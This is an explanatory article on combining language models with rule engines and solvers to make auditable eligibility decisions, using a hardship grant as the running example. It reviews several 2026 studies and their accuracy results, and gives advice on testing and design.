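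A more reliable approach is to have the reasons determine the outcome. The model could extract the income, residence, savings and funeral money, and a caseworker could then apply the policy to those facts and adopt the result as the office's decision. Alternatively, a program could apply the rules and derive the explanation from them, as a system called VERDICT does. Either way, the caseworker or program must be able to reach a different outcome from the one the model suggested, or the reasons will again only justify a decision already made.

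If a check finds that the stated reasons don't justify the outcome, the office should reopen the decision before anyone rewrites the letter. In the case of the 6,400 in savings, the applicant is entitled to the grant, so a better explanation of the refusal wouldn't help them.

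## Letting a program apply the rules

A language model can read the hardship file and leave the decision to an ordinary program. The model translates the written policy into formal rules once and turns each case record into a short list of facts. The program then applies the rules to the facts and returns the outcome. The same facts always produce the same decision, and the program's steps can serve as the reasons for it.

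Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, trace the idea of applying rules with a program back to 1986, when Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues encoded the British Nationality Act as a logic program. At that time, people had to write such rules by hand and enter the facts of every case. Language models can now do both jobs, so most of the remaining errors come from reading and translating the text.

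### The hardship grant as a program

The conditions of the grant fit in four lines:

```
income_ok      income < 1800
residence_ok   residence >= 12
savings_ok     savings - funeral <= 6000
due            income_ok and residence_ok and savings_ok
```

For each case, the model supplies the facts with their sources.

| Fact | Value | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | 1,650 | Known | Payslip |
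| residence | 14 | Known | Official register |
| savings | 6,400 | Known | Bank statement |
| funeral | 900 | Known | Bank statement |

A fact can also be missing from the file. If an office rule supplies a value for it, the fact is treated as assumed instead. For example, the office might add a rule that an applicant has no funeral plan unless a document mentions one. A refusal that depends on this rule should state the assumption, because the applicant may be able to correct it.

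The source column lets the program enforce the policy's rule on evidence. The program discards any fact that doesn't come from a payslip, a bank statement or an official record, so if the only evidence of residence were a neighbour's letter, it would treat residence as missing.

The program then checks whether the grant could be due given these facts, and whether it could fail to be due.

| Could be due | Could fail to be due | Outcome |
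|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Grant |
| No | Yes | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | Ask or refer |
| No | No | Refer, because the facts contradict each other |

With residence proven, the income of 1,650 is below the limit of 1,800, the 14 months in the area meet the minimum of 12, and the savings of 6,400 − 900 = 5,500 are within the limit. The grant must be due, so the program grants it. If the proof of residence is missing, the grant could be due or not, since 14 months in the area would be enough but five would not, so the program asks for the proof. If the proof is still missing and the income limit has also fallen to 1,600, the grant cannot be due, so the program refuses it without asking for the proof.

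When two documents give different figures, the model can enter both as alternatives. If it enters the income as either 1,650 or 1,870, both answers are yes, and the program refers the case to a person.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can check whether a decision is supported, as defined earlier. It searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, or proves that none exist. If φ stands for the rules and S for the facts, a grant is supported if "φ and S" has a solution and "not φ and S" has none.

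Marking each line true, false or unknown would be enough for this policy, but other policies need the solver. Suppose newcomers could also get the grant if they earned less than 1,700. An applicant earning 1,650 would then qualify however long they had lived in the area. Marking each route separately would leave both unknown and trigger an unnecessary request for the register entry. The solver would find that no length of residence leads to a refusal.

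The office also has to decide how the program handles missing information. Many logic languages treat a statement as false if they cannot prove it, so a missing register entry would wrongly lead to a refusal.

### From written policy to rules

An error in the translated rules can affect every later case, so the translation needs more checking than any single decision. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) describes a system that turns written rules about computer access into code, and warns that repeated runs on the same text may produce different code. An office should therefore approve one translation and keep it until the policy changes.

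*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes thirteen ways to combine language models with rules. In one, a model drafts a rule, software tests the draft on cases the model cannot see, and a person decides whether to adopt it. The researchers tried this with the sentence "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt." All five runs ended with a rule that passed six hidden cases, although two runs needed a correction first.

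Models repaired more faulty drafts when the error message named the fix. In a larger test with 12 policies, they repaired 14 of 15 within two attempts with such messages, and 8 of 15 when the message reported only a syntax error.

Hidden cases catch a mistake only if it changes the decision in at least one of them. If the model writes `income <= 1800` instead of `income < 1800`, the program still decides the original hardship case and its four variants correctly, because the error affects only applicants who earn exactly 1,800. The test set therefore needs a case at each limit as well as cases just above and below it.

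### Exceptions to exceptions

Simpson and colleagues tested models on rules whose exceptions have exceptions of their own. One set of 68 cases used an invented law on spacecraft crews. Its flight-readiness requirement has four parts:

- A: the applicant has at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- B: the applicant is 60 or older, which removes the need for A.
- C: the mission is orbital, which cancels the exemption in B.
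- D: the applicant has at least 1,000 flight hours, which is enough on its own.

An applicant therefore meets the requirement when

A or (B and not C) or D.

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies under D. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this applicant every time, apparently because it treated the exemption for veterans as though it depended on age.

In March 2026, Opus 4.6 decided 61 of the 68 cases correctly, and all seven mistakes were wrongful refusals. Simpson and colleagues then ran each of the seven cases ten more times, and the model failed all 70 trials, so taking a majority vote over repeated answers would not have helped.

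They also revised the prompt, telling the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warning it about chains of exceptions. Wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but wrongful approvals rose from zero to 20, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. The model approved an applicant with 499 flight hours, for example, and others whose medical certificates had expired.

This was only one revised prompt, and it harmed GPT-5.4 much less, raising its mistakes from zero to one. Other approaches, such as having the model evaluate each route separately before combining them, had not been tested as of July. But an office that counted only wrongful refusals would have considered the new prompt an improvement.

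By April, most of the original failures had disappeared.

| Model | Correct in March (of 68) | Correct in April (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68 | Not retested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 68 |

The prompt and model names were the same in both months, and nobody had announced a new version, so Simpson and colleagues conclude that the models had changed without notice. An outsider cannot tell whether a provider changed the model or only the way it runs. The test software could also be the cause. The researchers had already corrected one GPT-5.3 score from 27% to 64% after finding that their software cut off some responses. They also withdrew an earlier finding about reasoning effort because they could not reproduce it. Whatever the cause, the March score for Opus 4.6 did not reliably predict the results a user would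 have got in April.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and even the older models made few mistakes when the rules were simpler. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on 43 cases about the English-language requirement for British citizenship. The hardship policy, with its single exception for funeral money, is closer in complexity to that requirement than to the spacecraft law.

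### What the engine's perfect score measures

Simpson and colleagues compared the models with a rule engine that decided all 225 cases in their four test sets correctly. All three researchers work for Aethis, which develops the engine, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

The score measures agreement with rules that the researchers had encoded themselves, and the engine ran those same rules. It shows that the engine executes its rules reliably, but not that the rules match the law, because an encoding error would appear in both the engine's answer and the reference answer. Handschuh and colleagues call this kind of problem circular evaluation.

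The test also did not have a model translate the law into rules or extract the facts from documents, the two steps most likely to go wrong. The facts were supplied as typed fields instead.

A second, more independent comparison used 949 cases from nine LegalBench tasks, with reference answers from outside the company. Aethis's software drafted the rules from the published task descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts from each case, and the engine applied the rules. The table adds up the results for three tasks that the researchers chose and six that they drew at random.

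| System | Chosen tasks (99 cases) | Random tasks (850 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 with the engine | 96 (97%) | 804 (95%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 75 (76%) | 796 (94%) |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 88 (89%) | 791 (93%) |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 89 (90%) | 506 (60%) |

The engine's lead over the two Claude models was largest on the chosen tasks, which involve rules with several parts, such as the definition of hearsay. However, the researchers had seen the test cases for these tasks while improving their instructions, which may have helped the engine.

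Most of the random tasks ask a single question about a passage, so the engine has little to combine. Its lead over Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on these tasks could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 scored low largely because of the prompt. On one task, when the prompt contained worked examples, it answered "yes" to almost everything and got 83 of 154 cases right. Without the examples, it got 143 right, compared with the engine's 150.

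### Assumptions and reversals in VERDICT

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. A model translates the trial's criteria into formal conditions and searches the patient's record for the facts needed to check them. It marks each fact as observed (known), imputed under a stated policy on missing data (assumed), or unresolved (missing).

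A solver then produces the decision along with three things a reviewer can check:

- the derivation, which traces the decision back to the criteria and the facts
- the assumptions, which are the values that the decision takes for granted where the record is silent
- the pivotal conditions, which are a smallest set of changes that would reverse the outcome

The solver finds the pivotal conditions by holding the rules fixed and letting the facts change, with a penalty of one for each change. If the hardship applicant fails the 1,600 income limit, changing the income is enough to reverse the decision, and the office can write, "You would have qualified with an income below 1,600." Several single changes could reverse the original grant, such as a higher income or a shorter period of residence, but the solver reports only one of them.

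VERDICT returns only "eligible" or "ineligible", and it returns "eligible" whenever some values for the missing facts would satisfy the criteria. Given the hardship file without proof of residence, it would approve the grant and list "at least 12 months' residence" as an assumption. That is reasonable for trial matching if a clinician then checks the assumption. A grant office would pay without proof, so it needs the second check, which tests whether other values for the missing facts would make the applicant ineligible.

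It should not request documents for every assumption, though, because the solver assigns a value to each missing fact, including those that cannot affect the outcome.

On 363 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT had an F1 of 0.828 with GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.776 for the best system that used only prompting. VERDICT also beat the prompted systems with two other models. Another system that used a solver scored 0.700 with GPT-5-mini, so adding a solver does not guarantee better decisions.

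The researchers traced all 59 of VERDICT's disagreements with the reference answers in the GPT-5-mini test.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Missing information treated differently from the reference answers | 31 |
| Reference answers that reflected relevance rather than strict eligibility | 14 |
| Misread or wrongly translated text | 10 |
| Criteria that a patient's record cannot settle | 3 |
| Inclusion criteria absent from the input | 1 |

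More than half of the disagreements therefore arose because the test did not specify what to do when evidence was missing from the record. An office can avoid much of this by writing its policy on missing evidence before anyone builds the system.

Systems given the missing-data policy in a prompt reached the decision it required in only 65% to 68% of cases. Applying the policy to each condition first raised this to between 71% and 81%.

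The prompted systems' stated reasons were also a poor guide to what would change their decisions. When a system rejected a patient, the researchers edited the record so that its reasons no longer held, then ran it again. The decision changed in 27% to 65% of cases across systems. These rates are approximate, because a clinician judged only about 80% of a sample of the edits to be valid. In VERDICT, changing the pivotal conditions always reverses the decision, but this guarantee applies to the formal facts, and a model may still misread the documents those facts came from.

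A clinician also compared explanations without knowing which system had written them, and preferred VERDICT's to one prompted system's in 13 of 16 pairs and to another's in 11 of 16. The patient records were synthetic and much tidier than many real files.

### Clear rules and matters of judgment

A program helps most when the facts are easy to state and the calculation is hard. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) tested this in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, using three tasks from RuleArena and one on workplace conduct. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each policy into logic once. Other models then used a list of what to look for to extract the facts of each case, without seeing the full policy. In a grant office, this would keep the income limit from influencing how a model reads a payslip.

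The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with the better of its prompts in the middle column.

| Task | Policy in the prompt | Program applies the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 38% | 100% |
| Income tax | 10% | 31% |
| Basketball transactions | 25% | 48% |
| Workplace conduct | 95% | 96% |

The program also made decisions less sensitive to wording. When the researchers rephrased the baggage questions or added distractions, the program-based system still got 98% right, compared with 27% for the model that had the policy but no worked example in its prompt. It needed about a tenth as much text per question because the model no longer had to process the baggage rules each time.

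All four models in the study scored 31% on the tax problems, although they ranged from 8 billion to 120 billion parameters. If misreading had been the main problem, the stronger models would probably have done better. The encoded tax rules are a likelier cause, and Nair and colleagues say that some of their translations have known gaps. Faulty reference answers explain little of the low score, since Xiao and Cai found only 27 among the 300 tax problems.

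Newer models may not need the program for these problems. In Xiao and Cai's test, Haiku 5.5, GPT6 Luna and Gemma 4 matched the original tax answers in 65% to 80% of cases when the prompt included the policy. The two studies may have scored answers differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a capable model with the full rules can do better than a program with incomplete rules.

The written baggage rules left open which bags count as free, so the solver returned two or three possible answers in 94 of the 300 cases. Nair and colleagues added an instruction to choose the cheapest, and even the perfect baggage score depended on that choice. A programmer who fills such a gap is making policy, so in a grant office the people responsible for the policy should make these choices.

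The program made almost no difference on workplace conduct. The rules were short, such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs, and the hard part was deciding whether a message described a violation. The model did this when it extracted the facts, which left no further reasoning for the program to do.

In *Policy-as-Skill*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) show what happens when fixed rules take over too much of a decision. They packaged each policy with a version number, the evidence it needs and the situations that require human review. They then added a controller that could override the model's answer and compared the results on 600 cases.

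| Task | Without controller | With controller |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about policy | 40.7% | 32.0% |
| Compliance checks | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Risk classification | 70.7% | 47.3% |
| Conflict detection | 40.7% | 100% |

The controller changed 401 answers. It corrected 181 wrong ones, made 137 right ones wrong and replaced 83 wrong ones with other wrong ones. Overall accuracy rose by seven points, but on the cases other than conflict detection it fell from 58.2% to 48.2%. The controller scored 100% on the conflict-detection cases, but their reference answer was always "needs review", so a controller that sent every case to review would have scored the same.

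The evidence is limited, because the study tested one small model on invented policies and used answers from a single expert. The researchers had also used the test cases to develop the system. Their advice is still sensible. They recommend using fixed rules for explicit prohibitions, missing mandatory evidence and required escalation, and leaving questions of interpretation to the model and human reviewers.

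### Errors that the program passes on

If the model reads a payslip of 1,850 as 1,650, the program will grant the application and produce a derivation with no logical errors. In one of Nair and colleagues' tax cases, a small model copied $29,314 as $29,114, and the final amount changed by $1,956. In a basketball case, it assigned the salary the text gave for a new contract to an old one.

Handschuh and colleagues reduce such errors by having the model copy the passage that supports each fact. Software then checks that the passage occurs in the document and that a rule allows that kind of document to establish the fact. For the hardship grant, this would catch an invented register entry and exclude the neighbour's letter, but it would not catch a genuine salary from the wrong month. The check can also be too strict for a weak model. One model with 8 billion parameters extracted 60% of values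 correctly on its own but only 45% with the check, which rejected correct values when the model quoted them badly.

The software that connects the model to the program needs testing too. Handschuh and colleagues examined a system that recorded "yes" whenever it could not reach the model meant to judge an answer. In a grant office, the same mistake could cause the software to record during an outage that an applicant had proved residence, even though the model had not checked the evidence.

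Wrongly encoded rules are harder to notice, because they produce consistent decisions with tidy explanations. DeonticBench's faulty reference programs passed their tests because their errors cancelled out. Someone who knows the policy should therefore read the encoded rules line by line, including the exceptions, and also check the outcomes of test cases.

Encoding a vague term in a program does not make it precise. Suppose the hardship policy excluded only "reasonable" funeral savings. A program could contain the line `reasonable(funeral)`, but someone or something still has to decide whether 900 is reasonable. The office could set a limit of 3,000, but that changes the policy and needs approval from whoever is responsible for it. The office could also ask a caseworker or a model. If it asks a model, the outcome depends on the model's judgment even though a program returns it.

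Discretionary clauses raise a different problem because they permit two outcomes even when everyone agrees on the facts. An example is "the office may waive the residence condition in exceptional circumstances". The program can establish that the applicant does not meet the residence condition and has asked for a waiver, then send the case to someone with the authority to decide. If the program treated "may" as "must", it would grant every such request, and if it left the clause out, it would refuse them all.

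### Choosing a design

A program is not always worth the work. Handschuh and colleagues compared a model that applied all the rules itself with a system in which rules controlled the questions and the decision. On invented interviews with up to 48 questions, the model alone was right at least 58 times out of 60, which was not measurably worse than the rule-based system. It was right 39 times out of 60 at 64 questions and 31 times out of 60 at 96. The rule-based system made no mistakes in 770 runs.

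The model alone also reviewed a set of five easy documents correctly in all 12 runs, at less than half the cost. When it had to compile complete lists from 100 agreements, it got none of six lists exactly right. The rule-based system answered all ten of its questions about those agreements correctly. Handschuh and colleagues built the rule engine they tested, and most of their cases were synthetic, so an office should not treat 64 as a general threshold.

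The type of rule is a better starting point than the number of rules.

| Type of rule | Suggested design | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A few clear conditions, with a capable model | Direct prompting may be enough if it passes the office's tests | The hardship policy as written |
| Calculations, nested exceptions or many conditions | The model extracts facts and a program decides | An income limit that varies with residence, age and disability |
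| Required evidence or a strict prohibition | A program blocks the decision, even if a model handles the rest | No grant without proof of residence |
| A term that needs judgment | A person decides, with the relevant facts set out | "Reasonable" funeral savings |
| Discretion | A person with authority decides | A waiver in exceptional circumstances |

One policy can contain several of these types, and each part can have its own design. The hardship office could let a program handle income, residence and savings while a caseworker considers waivers. Handschuh and colleagues describe a version in which a model also assesses the cases that the rules leave open. The caseworker receives the model's assessment as an advisory note.

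Direct prompting might decide the hardship grant just as accurately as a program, but the office may also need to show an applicant exactly which condition failed, or reproduce a decision two years later. It can do both with a program if it saves the facts, the sources and the version of the rules. For a small scheme with few applications and a caseworker who reads every file, building and maintaining the program may cost more than these advantages are worth.

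### When to test again

When the policy changes, the office needs to write a new version of the rules and test it. If the income limit falls to 1,600, the program should now refuse the applicant with an income of 1,650 but still give the grant to someone with an income of 1,500 and the same other facts. The office needs to test both kinds of case, because an edit to one line can accidentally affect another. It should keep the old version to explain earlier decisions.

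The office should also retest after changing the prompt, the model or the hosting service, and before accepting a new kind of document. A payslip in an unfamiliar layout can cause errors even if the rules haven't changed.

Scheduled tests are also necessary because a provider may change a model without telling anyone. Simpson and colleagues argue that a compiled set of rules avoids this problem, which is true when staff enter the facts. But if a model reads the files, as Sonnet 4.6 did in the LegalBench comparison, an unannounced change can still alter the facts that reach the program.

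The office can find the source of a changed decision by keeping two sets of tests. One pairs documents with the facts the model should extract, and the other pairs facts with the outcomes the rules should produce. If only the first set fails, the model's reading of the documents has changed, and if the second fails, someone has altered the rules or the program.

These tests are cheap to run. Simpson and colleagues put the cost of GPT-5.4 at about two cents per case, so testing it on 200 cases would cost about $4. Opus 4.6's results changed within about six weeks, so testing once a year is not enough. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.3 between the March and April tests, so the researchers could not repeat their experiment on it. An office should therefore have a tested replacement ready and keep the old model's responses for comparison.
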